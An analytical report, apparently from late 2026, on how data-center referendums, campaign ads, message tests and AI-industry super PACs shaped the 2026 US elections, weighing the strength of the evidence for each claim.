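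The industry won its clearest victory on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas. Voters there approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). Opponents had forced votes on two city ordinances, one authorizing $50 billion for equipment and improvements and the other $5 billion for land. Neither vote directly decided whether the data center would be built, so a resident who disliked the project but expected construction to continue anyway could still have voted yes.

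Counting Clarksville, opponents of development had won 46 of 49 votes in 2026, according to Ballotpedia. Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on a 180-day moratorium on December 8. Mandan, North Dakota, was due to vote on December 15 on whether to ban data centers that use 25 megawatts or more. Mandan's question is much more direct than Harwood's was, so it will be a better test of opinion in a state where the industry has won before.

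### Which places got to vote

These places are not a random sample of American towns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) found that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. Citizen-led measures need people to collect signatures, so they don't arise in towns where nobody objects to data centers.

Opponents also need a law that lets them force a vote. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax breaks. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. The city council in Mason, Michigan, avoided a vote by repealing the ordinance that residents had challenged.

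State rules probably help explain why Ohio held half of the November contests. Its constitution lets residents of cities and villages petition for local votes. Ohio and Illinois each have more than 200 data centers, but Illinois had only seven measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Texas and Virginia have had more data-center construction than almost anywhere else, but neither held any of these votes.

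Even so, the lopsided results do not seem to depend mainly on where the votes took place. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers. In the national exit poll, 76% of voters opposed having a data center in their community. Those figures are close to the 73% who voted for restrictions across Lundry's 47 measures. If opinion elsewhere is similar, opponents would win in most towns that held a vote, at least where the industry did not campaign hard.

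Republican and Democratic places seem to have voted much alike. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between the parties in the areas that passed restrictions, but Persily gave no figures. The exit poll suggests there would be some difference, since 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. At those rates, a town with 70 Republicans for every 30 Democrats would vote about 70% against a data center, and a town with 70 Democrats for every 30 Republicans would vote about 80% against.

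Two of the larger contests don't fit that pattern. Morgan County, which Trump carried easily in 2024, voted 88% for restrictions, and Alhambra, a Democratic city near Los Angeles, voted 83% to lock in its ban. If 60% of Morgan County's voters were Republicans, at least four in five of them must have supported restrictions. Local opposition can evidently override the party difference in the polls. Two places are too few to show how often that happens, but comparing each measure's precinct results with the same precincts' votes for president could.

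### Why people opposed data centers

Lundry sees the landslides as part of voters' anger about the cost of living. Ballot measures let people vote against a data center that they expect to raise their power bill, while they have no such vote on grocery prices. When TrueDot asked about worries over data centers, higher electricity bills were the most common answer, but only 23% of respondents gave it. Harms from AI and strain on the power grid followed at 15% each, then water use at 13%. OpenAI, which needs data centers and has an interest in how people see AI, paid for the survey.

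The Salata Institute, a climate research institute at Harvard, found that expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor it studied in whether people would support a data center nearby. In November 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they would support one and how they thought a large facility nearby would affect jobs, growth, pollution, electricity prices and their quality of life. Those who expected lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support a data center than those who expected higher prices. That difference shrank by about half once the researchers accounted for the other four effects, because people who worried about bills tended to worry about other things too.

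"Quality of life" is vague, and the finding is partly circular because someone who dislikes a project for any reason will probably say it would make life worse. The survey also didn't ask about AI, so any unease about the technology could have shown up only in answers about quality of life.

A data center scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), compared with 0.37 for a petrochemical plant, 0.57 for a car factory and 0.61 for an e-commerce warehouse. People judged data centers much as they judged other industry. Dislike of AI could account for some of the gap between the data center and the warehouse, but so could the data center's use of power and water. The score would probably be lower now, because opposition grew sharply in 2026.

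Some of the anger was about secrecy. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* that Harwood's mayor signed a confidentiality agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025, and that Swartz said residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves. A referendum lets those voters overrule the officials who approved a project, as residents did in Wilmington.

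The best evidence that feelings about AI affect views of data centers comes from Cygnal's focus groups, where some participants called data centers "soulless" or worried about surveillance. The moderators explained that data centers also support GPS navigation and Netflix, but this persuaded few of the doubters, who replied that those services already worked well without more data centers. Persily likewise thought that broader anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the buildings. But focus groups are small and can't show how common these views were among people who voted on the measures.

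Opposition to data centers depends heavily on their location, which suggests that AI isn't the main objection. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. The survey of AI users described earlier also suggests that AI isn't the main objection, since heavy users opposed a nearby data center almost as often as people who didn't use AI.

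This is especially strong evidence that the ballot results don't measure concern about catastrophic risk. Someone who fears losing control of advanced AI has as much reason to oppose a data center in Texas as one in Trenton. The 40% who opposed data centers nationally could include people with that fear, but they could also be worried about the power grid.

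## Campaign messages about AI

Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on ads about data centers in the 2026 general election, and almost all were negative, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Most of the ads were about prices and corruption. In tests on survey respondents, messages about jobs and children also did well, while messages about human extinction did badly. There is no good evidence yet that any of these messages changed an election result.

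### How a message test works

A *message test* is an experiment that randomly assigns people campaign messages and then compares their answers. Unlike a conjoint experiment, which varies the candidates, it varies what people hear about them. For example, half the respondents might watch an ad about data centers while a control group watches something unrelated to politics, and then everyone says how they would vote. If 48% of the first group and 46% of the control group choose the Democrat, the ad's estimated effect is two percentage points.

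Chance can easily produce a gap of that size. A pollster would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point effect. Fewer would be enough if the survey also asked people about their vote before showing them the ad.

A change in vote choice is the most direct evidence of persuasion. Agreement with a message is weaker evidence, because people often held the same view before they heard it. Some researchers ask people whether a message would make them sign a petition or call a legislator. The answers measure stated willingness to act, which may be only weakly related to how people vote.

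Effects also shrink outside the survey. Respondents watch the whole ad, hear no reply from the other side and answer a minute later. Voters may be in the kitchen when the ad comes on, and they may not vote for another month. Suppose an ad moves survey respondents by 2 points. In the campaign it reaches 60% of voters, half of them pay attention, and a quarter of the effect lasts until election day:

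2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.15 points

These numbers are invented, but field experiments have found effects at least this small. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier experiments with nine new ones. Campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and left others alone. The average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. Campaigns did persuade some voters when they contacted them months ahead, but the effect faded. Most of the experiments tested canvassing, phone calls or mail, so they are less informative about television.

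Kalla and Broockman found one exception that could apply to AI. Campaigns sometimes persuaded voters when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to identify voters who would care about it. Supporting tax breaks for data centers might be such a position.

Survey tests can still help a campaign choose between ads. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) analyzed 146 experiments run by American campaigns in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The ads differed in persuasiveness by small but useful amounts. Common theories about what makes an ad persuasive did not predict the best ads well, and the theories' accuracy varied with the context. An AI message that tested best in 2025 may therefore not have been the best one to air in November 2026.

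### What the tests on AI measured

Blue Rose Research came closest to measuring persuasion. Between January 2025 and March 2026, it tested more than 1,000 social-media and influencer-style videos in surveys and estimated how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos that combined AI with economic populism raised support more than videos on other topics did.

It is hard to tell how much of that effect came from the message about AI. In one example script, the narrator warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. The narrator then promises a new job to anyone who loses one to AI, income protection of up to $250,000, health care without premiums and protection from losing a home, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. Viewers might like the health care promise and not care much about AI. To find out, Blue Rose could test the same promises in a video that never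 mentions AI. Its presentation plots the results as dots on a chart but doesn't give the average effect or the number of AI videos.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared six worries about AI in a survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. The survey tested 18 short messages, three on each worry: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the danger that AI could cause human extinction). Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the best and worst in each set.

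Researchers can score a message in this kind of test by subtracting the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then dividing by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 3,500 times, with 1,200 best picks and 600 worst picks, would score 0.17. Every best pick comes with a worst pick for another message, so some messages will score badly even if all 18 are effective. Trippenbach and colleagues describe no control group, so their results show which messages people preferred but not whether any message changed anyone's mind.

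Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which were the most consistent. Messages about existential risk came last and did badly in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Some messages about catastrophic risk did well. Weapons of mass destruction also threaten mass death, and messages about them came third, doing best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message can pull down the theme's average. In the mental-health theme, a message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality did very badly, while the other two got about as many best picks as worst picks.

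Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, but they point out that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. Their explanation is reasonable, but their test can't distinguish it from a simpler one, that the three extinction messages were poorly written.

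It is also unclear whether the test measured willingness to act. Trippenbach and colleagues say in one place that it identified the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative, and in another that people were asked which messages were most and least "compelling". Their focus groups are another reason to be cautious about messages on jobs. Participants cared a lot about losing work to AI but rarely connected it to political action, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

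Internet searches provide some evidence of what people do unprompted. Worldwide searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with searches about AI and suicide after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Earlier warnings about extinction had produced no similar rise. This fits the strong results for messages about children, but searches show curiosity about the news rather than decisions about how to vote.

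Opponents of regulation often argue that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the American lead. Most chose stricter rules, and more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, according to Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The poll measured policy preferences, so it doesn't show whether hearing the China argument reduces support for regulation. Testing that would require showing the argument to a random half of respondents and comparing their support with the other half's. In a March 2025 survey by the same firm, most voters also supported maintaining America's lead in AI, so the argument could well change some minds.

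Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, measured voters' agreement with quotations from five public figures, without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The pope's statement is much easier to agree with than Hawley's because it criticizes nobody, so the 16-point gap between them doesn't show that a candidate would gain more votes by quoting the pope.

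| Test | Respondents or material | What it measured | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Rose Research | More than 1,000 videos, January 2025–March 2026 | Persuasion toward Democrats, within a survey | AI populism did best |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people, October 2025 | Preference among messages, possibly willingness to act | Jobs and children did best, existential risk worst |
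| Change Research | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Policy preference | Most chose stricter rules over the lead in AI |
| Toscano and Stone | Almost 6,200 people | Agreement | 60% agreed with the pope, 32% with Andreessen |

### What campaigns aired

The ads covered a narrower range of worries than the tests did. In Ohio, Democratic Senate candidate Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted the "Face of Data Centers", and Brown's supporters accused Husted of giving corporations tax breaks that raised electric bills. Republicans made similar arguments. A group supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor of Florida, spent over $2.5 million on an ad promising to protect families from data centers that raise utility rates, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

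Very few advertisers defended data centers. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, told Otterbein and Thompson that it could not identify a single openly positive ad. But its *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) had described one in late August, by the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the consulting firm Absecon Group found 10 campaigns that defended data centers in online ads and 636 that criticized them or called for more regulation.

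Estimates of the amount spent range from $3.26 million to $173 million, because researchers counted different ads over different periods.

| Count | Period in 2026 | Races | Ads counted | Spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absecon, reported by Greenwood | To September | All levels | Meta and Google ads mentioning data centers | $3.26 million |
| AdImpact | January to late August | All levels | Broadcast ads with data centers as one of up to three main issues | $7.6 million |
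| NPR, from AdImpact data | January to August | Governor, House and Senate | Ads mentioning data centers | Over $45 million |
| Tech Oversight | July 1 to October 30 | Governor, House and Senate | Ads about data centers, Big Tech, surveillance or children's online safety | About $60 million |
| Otterbein and Thompson, from AdImpact data | General election, to October 31 | Federal and state, including a legislative race | Ads about data centers | $173 million |

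Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found technology messages in 136 races: 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. Its $60 million estimate is about a third of Otterbein and Thompson's total, even though it covers more subjects. One reason is that Tech Oversight had no access to AdImpact's data and searched broadcast captions through a monitoring service that misses some stations and all streaming television. It also left out state legislative races, and one such race near Philadelphia accounted for over $4 million of the larger total. Tech Oversight attributes the $60 million only to "some estimates", so the rest of the difference is hard to explain.

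AdImpact's data also produced two different totals for roughly the same months. NPR counted $12.8 million for the Georgia governor's race alone, more than AdImpact's entire total of $7.6 million. Several of the Georgia ads used data centers to accuse a Republican candidate, Burt Jones, of corruption. Such ads could mention data centers without AdImpact listing them among the ads' main issues. AdImpact's lower figure also covers only broadcast ads.

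The spending gap between the parties depends on the period. NPR found that they had spent almost equal amounts by the end of August, about $22 million for Republicans and $21 million for Democrats. But more than half of the Republican spending was in Georgia, much of it to attack Jones, who lost a June runoff for the Republican nomination. In the general election, Democrats spent $140 million, five times the Republicans' $28 million. Over half of the money went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

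Even $173 million is only about 1.5% of the $11.6 billion in political ad spending that AdImpact projected for the 2026 elections. In late August, AdImpact ranked data centers 43rd of 78 issues in political ads.

None of these counts measures how many ads mentioned the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Oversight mentions candidates "warning of AI's dangers" but gives no number for them in its main figures. The search terms it lists include "data center", "big tech" and "surveillance", but not "AI" or "superintelligence". Its search could therefore have missed an ad about losing control of AI and included one about police cameras. The most common theme it found was that Big Tech and data centers raise the cost of living or corrupt Washington, so ads about catastrophic risk were probably a small minority. Someone with access to ad transcripts could count these ads in a few days.

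The spending totals also exclude ads on other subjects, so they don't show how much the AI industry's super PACs spent to influence elections.

### Whether the ads worked

Campaign operatives told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were performing poorly. Tech Oversight was more optimistic about these ads. It argued that campaigns test messages before paying to air them, so more than 130 Democratic campaigns must have found that this one helped.

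Both arguments rely on private tests that outsiders can't check. Tech Oversight, which advocates tougher rules on technology companies, also treats the campaigns' decisions as more independent than they were, since campaigns copy each other and take advice from the same consultants and party committees. The operatives may only have meant that attacks on data centers did worse than attacks over health care or grocery prices. A data center message could still win some votes, but a campaign would do better to spend its money on a stronger one.

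Dave Vorland found in a post-election analysis that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse, which seems to support the operatives. Reason, which reported the analysis, gave no figures and didn't say whether "worse" meant a lower vote share, a smaller gain since 2024 or fewer wins.

If it meant a lower share of the vote, the pattern could appear even if the ads helped, because Democrats tend to get a smaller share in close races and Republican districts, whatever their ads say. Tech Oversight found technology messages in 86% of toss-up Senate races, all toss-up races for governor, and 74% of the Republican-held House districts that Democrats were trying hardest to win, but in only about half of the vulnerable districts that Democrats already held.

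The table shows an invented example with 100 Democratic candidates, in which featuring data centers in campaign messages adds one percentage point to a candidate's vote share everywhere.

| Type of district | Featured data centers | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close | 30 candidates, average 51% | 10 candidates, average 50% |
| Safely Democratic | 12 candidates, average 66% | 48 candidates, average 65% |
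| All | 42 candidates, average 55.3% | 58 candidates, average 62.4% |

Candidates who featured data centers did about seven points worse overall, even though the ads helped every one of them. Comparing each result with the Democratic share in the same district in 2024 would remove much of this bias, but not all of it. Republicans also spend more in close districts, which could hold down the Democrats' gains there, and candidates who are already losing may be more willing to try an unfamiliar issue.

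Victories by individual candidates aren't good evidence that the ads worked either. AdImpact listed Brown, Rebecca Cooke of Wisconsin and Paige Cognetti of Pennsylvania among the Democrats advertising on data centers. All three defeated Republican incumbents, but many other Democrats won too. Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2025) examined the 2024 campaign and found that spending more on ads doesn't guarantee success. Democrats heavily outspent Republicans on television that fall but lost ground in the Senate.

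Some evidence supports Reason's explanation that Republicans had also turned against data centers. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates in both parties rushing to distance themselves from projects their own leaders had sought. In Wisconsin's race for governor, a group supporting the Democrat, David Crowley, promised he would stop data centers from raising energy bills. His Republican opponent, Tom Tiffany, called him "Data center David Crowley" and accused him of protecting tax breaks for the facilities. A voter who saw both ads could reasonably have concluded that both candidates opposed data centers.

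But Tech Oversight's figures suggest that direct clashes like this were uncommon outside races for governor. It found 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican campaigns using technology messages in 136 races, so both parties must have run such ads in at least 17 races. The minimum was 7 of the 19 races for governor, 9 of the 100 House races and 1 of the 17 Senate races. In the typical House race on the list, only the Democrat advertised on the subject.

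Republicans could move closer to Democrats on data centers without buying ads. Isenstadt (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Trump's pollster had advised Republican candidates to stress conditions on data-center development. A Republican operative told NPR that the most popular answer the party had seen was to allow data centers if they paid for their own energy. Husted had introduced a bill along those lines, but Ohio Republicans spent nothing on data-center ads. Democrats there spent almost $28 million. The Republican position left Democrats some room to take a tougher one, such as a pause on construction.

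If Reason is right, Democrats' ads about data centers should have done better against Republicans who defended them than against those who also attacked them. Researchers could check this by combining AdImpact's records with candidates' positions and the 2024 results, although few Republicans were still defending data centers by November.

A better test would compare counties in different television markets, much like comparing precincts near a proposed data center with those farther away. Market boundaries often cut through congressional districts, so people in one county may see a candidate's ads every night while people in the next county see none. A bigger Democratic gain in the county that saw the ads would suggest that they helped. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of ads about data centers from that of other ads in the same market, for example by comparing districts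 where Democrats bought similar amounts of airtime but featured different issues.

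## Candidates who ran on regulating AI and the money for and against them

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks that disagree about how strictly the government should regulate AI.

The two sides fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the author of a state AI safety law, finished second. In November, the network that had opposed Bores lost its biggest general-election contest, in South Carolina. Other explanations fit both results at least as well as voters' views on AI do, although people on both sides treated the results as verdicts on AI.

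### The two networks

The political network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation and a single national standard that would override stricter state laws. The *Leading the Future* page of Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, uses election-filing data and lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. The network spends on Democratic contests through a committee called Think Big and on Republican ones through American Mission. In October 2026 it began running ads through Building the Future, a committee for candidates who support data centers.

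Public First started a few months later to counter it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads its Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, leads its Defending Our Values PAC. Most of the PACs' money comes from a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't disclose its donors. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

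Anthropic barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The restriction may have made little difference, since $20 million for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's staff also gave directly to the super PACs. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei and almost as much from researcher Peter Lofgren.

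Both networks announced much larger totals than their super PACs reported to the Federal Election Commission. Axios published the announced totals in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raised, by its own account | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
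| Raised by its super PACs, from filings | $80.8 million | About $30 million by September 30, without transfers between them |
| Spent for or against candidates, from filings | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |

The announced totals probably include money held by nonprofits, and perhaps unpaid pledges. Public First's spending is the sum of the $18.5 million that Transformer lists for Jobs and Democracy and the $7.9 million in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. Together the two networks spent $64 million on candidates. Smaller groups, including You Can Push Back, which favors regulation, and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, spent the remaining $15 million or so of the $79 million.

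The networks' policies are closer than their rivalry suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both support some guardrails and protections for children online. They differ most over whether national rules should replace state ones, though Carson would accept that if Congress passed comprehensive rules. Leading the Future eventually supported Bores's law, the RAISE Act, after New York's governor weakened it. The group still spent millions to keep him out of Congress, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

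### The primary in Manhattan

New York's 12th District is so Democratic that its primary on June 23, 2026 effectively chose the retiring Jerry Nadler's successor. Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, made AI regulation a key part of his campaign. According to Newsday, the RAISE Act requires major AI companies to report how they guard against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people, such as an AI system engineering a new virus. Few candidates in 2026 had a record so closely tied to concern about catastrophic risks from AI.

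His main rival, Micah Lasher, was also a state assemblyman and had once worked for Nadler. Lasher campaigned on housing, affordability and his long experience in Democratic politics. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg endorsed him, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports.

Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, took 11%, Nina Schwalbe 7% and George Conway 6%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan*.

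Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Before the vote, Carson told the Associated Press that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way." A voter who wanted stricter rules could therefore have chosen either man, so the result is no evidence of whether these voters wanted AI regulation and little evidence of how important it was to them.

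#### How much each side spent

Reports of spending on Bores's behalf range from about $11 million to $19 million, mainly because they include different groups and stop at different dates. The lowest figure comes from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a daily log of election filings. Two others come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

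| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | What the money for Bores includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | $10.8 million | $8.1 million | Public First, up to the day before the primary |
| NOTUS | $13 million | $8 million | Public First |
| Sledge | About $13.1 million | About $8.2 million | Public First, from a combined total of $21.3 million |
| Sataua | $15 million | $8.1 million | Public First, with no explanation for the higher figure |
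| City & State, from Politico | $18 million | $8 million | Public First and a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | All super PACs in favor of AI safety rules |

Public First most likely spent $13 million and other groups another $5 million or $6 million. Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, paid for one of those other groups. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million.

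On those numbers, Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him. But a super PAC backed by Bloomberg also spent $10 million to promote Lasher. Together with the AI money against Bores, that came to about $18 million, nearly the same as the money for Bores. Sataua puts all outside spending in the race at over $40 million, so other groups spent too.

Think Big also spent earlier than Jobs and Democracy. It had spent $2.4 million attacking Bores by the end of March and $6.3 million by June 5. Jobs and Democracy had spent $3.5 million by June 5, then spent twice that much in the last 17 days, so voters had heard the attacks for months before most of the replies.

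#### What each side said it proved

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race. He believes the backlash against its ads lifted Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

Bores rose from under 10% to 35%. But he said the race "started with AI megadonors pledging $10 million to stop me", so the period before the attacks was the very beginning of the campaign, when many voters had probably not heard of him or chosen a candidate. Serious candidates tend to gain as undecided voters make up their minds, and Bores also had $18 million of advertising supporting him. The early polls can't distinguish the effects of these factors from a backlash against the attacks.

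Leading the Future didn't celebrate the defeat. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said only that it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework. Calvin took this as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. The network may also have held back because the winner had co-sponsored the same law. NOTUS counted the result as one of the network's first victories in a competitive race.

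Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought Public First had also fallen short of its goal, which was to show that it could elect a champion of AI regulation. He told Rogelberg that super PACs also spend money to send a message to other politicians. If so, an assemblyman in another state who saw $8 million of attacks on Bores might drop an AI bill even if the attacks hadn't changed any votes.

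In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either. This suggests he thought Democratic voters disliked AI companies' money on both sides of the race.

Bores would have tied if two in every 100 voters had switched to him from Lasher. Leading the Future's attacks could have moved that many voters, and so could Nadler's endorsement of Lasher or Bloomberg's $10 million. Bores's share of the vote also doesn't show how much AI money affected it. He would have finished with 35% whether the attacks took away six points and the ads supporting him added six, or neither had any effect. No public exit poll appears to have covered these voters' reasons.

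### Primaries in other states

In other races, the candidates the networks supported nearly always won. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to CNBC. Two had primaries still to come, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois had lost, after the network spent $1.4 million supporting him. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

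Most of these victories are poor evidence that the money worked. In the Texas runoffs on May 26, the two networks supported a total of four candidates, and all four won by 10 to 38 points. A few hundred thousand dollars rarely moves a result that far, so the networks had probably chosen people who were already ahead.

AI money is more likely to have decided the race in North Carolina's 4th District. Jobs and Democracy, funded by donors who wanted stronger AI safeguards, supported the incumbent, Valerie Foushee. She beat Nida Allam, a challenger backed by Senator Bernie Sanders, by just over 1,000 votes. CND Salisbury's *We have a plan to expose the dark-money tricks upending our elections* (2026), a fundraising appeal, says that $1.3 million from AI interests "almost surely decided the race". That claim is too strong, because about 500 people switching sides would have changed the result,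 and almost anything in the campaign, including the ads, could easily have moved that many.

Public First Action gave $500,000 to a super PAC called Abundant Future, which spent $621,000 opposing Saikat Chakrabarti in California's 11th District. This money would not be included in a count of spending by Public First's own super PACs.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his race for the state Senate in June after attacking AI super PACs during the campaign. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop a bill that would have required transparency from AI companies. On the day Fiefia won, the Republican congressman Blake Moore beat Karianne Lisonbee, who had tried to make his position on a huge proposed data center a central issue. Moore hadn't opposed the project, although he called for local people to have a say over water. These results suggest that a Republican could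 win after defying the AI industry or after declining to fight a data center.

### Ads that didn't mention AI

Many voters who saw these groups' ads would not have known that AI companies' executives or investors paid for them. An American Mission ad for Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate, called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" (Texas Tribune, 2026). Its closest reference to AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $372,000 airing the ad, and Gober won the nomination.

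Political Bytes (2026), a digest of news coverage, reported in February that both networks' early primary ads in Texas, North Carolina and New York focused on issues such as immigration and health care because voters cared more about those than about AI.

Leading the Future may also have avoided the subject because its position was unpopular. An ad promoting a candidate's support for lighter rules could have lost votes even if voters cared a great deal about AI. Public First did not have this problem, since large majorities wanted more regulation, and its strategists had good reason to talk about AI safety if they thought it would win primaries. Their choice of other subjects suggests that they considered AI a weak motive for voting, at least early in 2026. Their judgment is not evidence about voters, and it may have changed as opposition to data centers grew.

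It is hard to tell from filings who advised the networks on such decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's reporting, says that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint alleging that this hid the consultants and pollsters who did the work. Leading the Future said its methods were legal, and the election commission didn't have enough members to rule on the complaint.

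### The retreat before November

The two networks spent much more on the primaries than on the general election, although in mid-July Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had said the biggest spending might still be ahead. Sledge, who covers politics for The Intercept, found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million.

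Only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of filings and independent race ratings. The share was low because the networks had spent about 86% of their money before the general election began, and Leading the Future then put most of the rest into safe seats. About 31% of its general-election money, or $2.3 million, went to competitive races.

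Leading the Future could have afforded to spend more, since it still had $34 million. It spent some of that in the last week and finished with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. A poll for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher rules, seems to support him: about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who they knew had help from an AI super PAC. This was a vote-switching question from a sponsor with a stake in the answer, so the result greatly overstates how many votes a candidate would lose over such help. It might still have persuaded a nervous campaign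 manager to do without the money.

Donors who want influence over laws also have reason to choose safe seats. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggested that the aim might be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", because a few members can be enough to stop a bill. An incumbent who is certain to return is a more dependable ally than a challenger who may lose. This would explain the choice of seats even if AI were popular with the public, but not why a network with $34 million spent so little of it.

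### South Carolina

The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. Trump had picked Darline Graham to replace her late brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, and she won the Republican runoff on August 25, according to Scripps News' *Sen. Darline Graham wins GOP primary runoff to replace her late brother* (2026). In November she lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, 46.7% to 51.1%.

Published totals for Leading the Future's spending on Graham rose from $4.1 million to $4.8 million and then $5.2 million, probably as later filings came in. All three totals appear to include the runoff. By October 26, the network had spent only about $2.3 million on all competitive general-election races, so much of the Graham money must have gone to beating other Republicans in August or to the campaign's final week.

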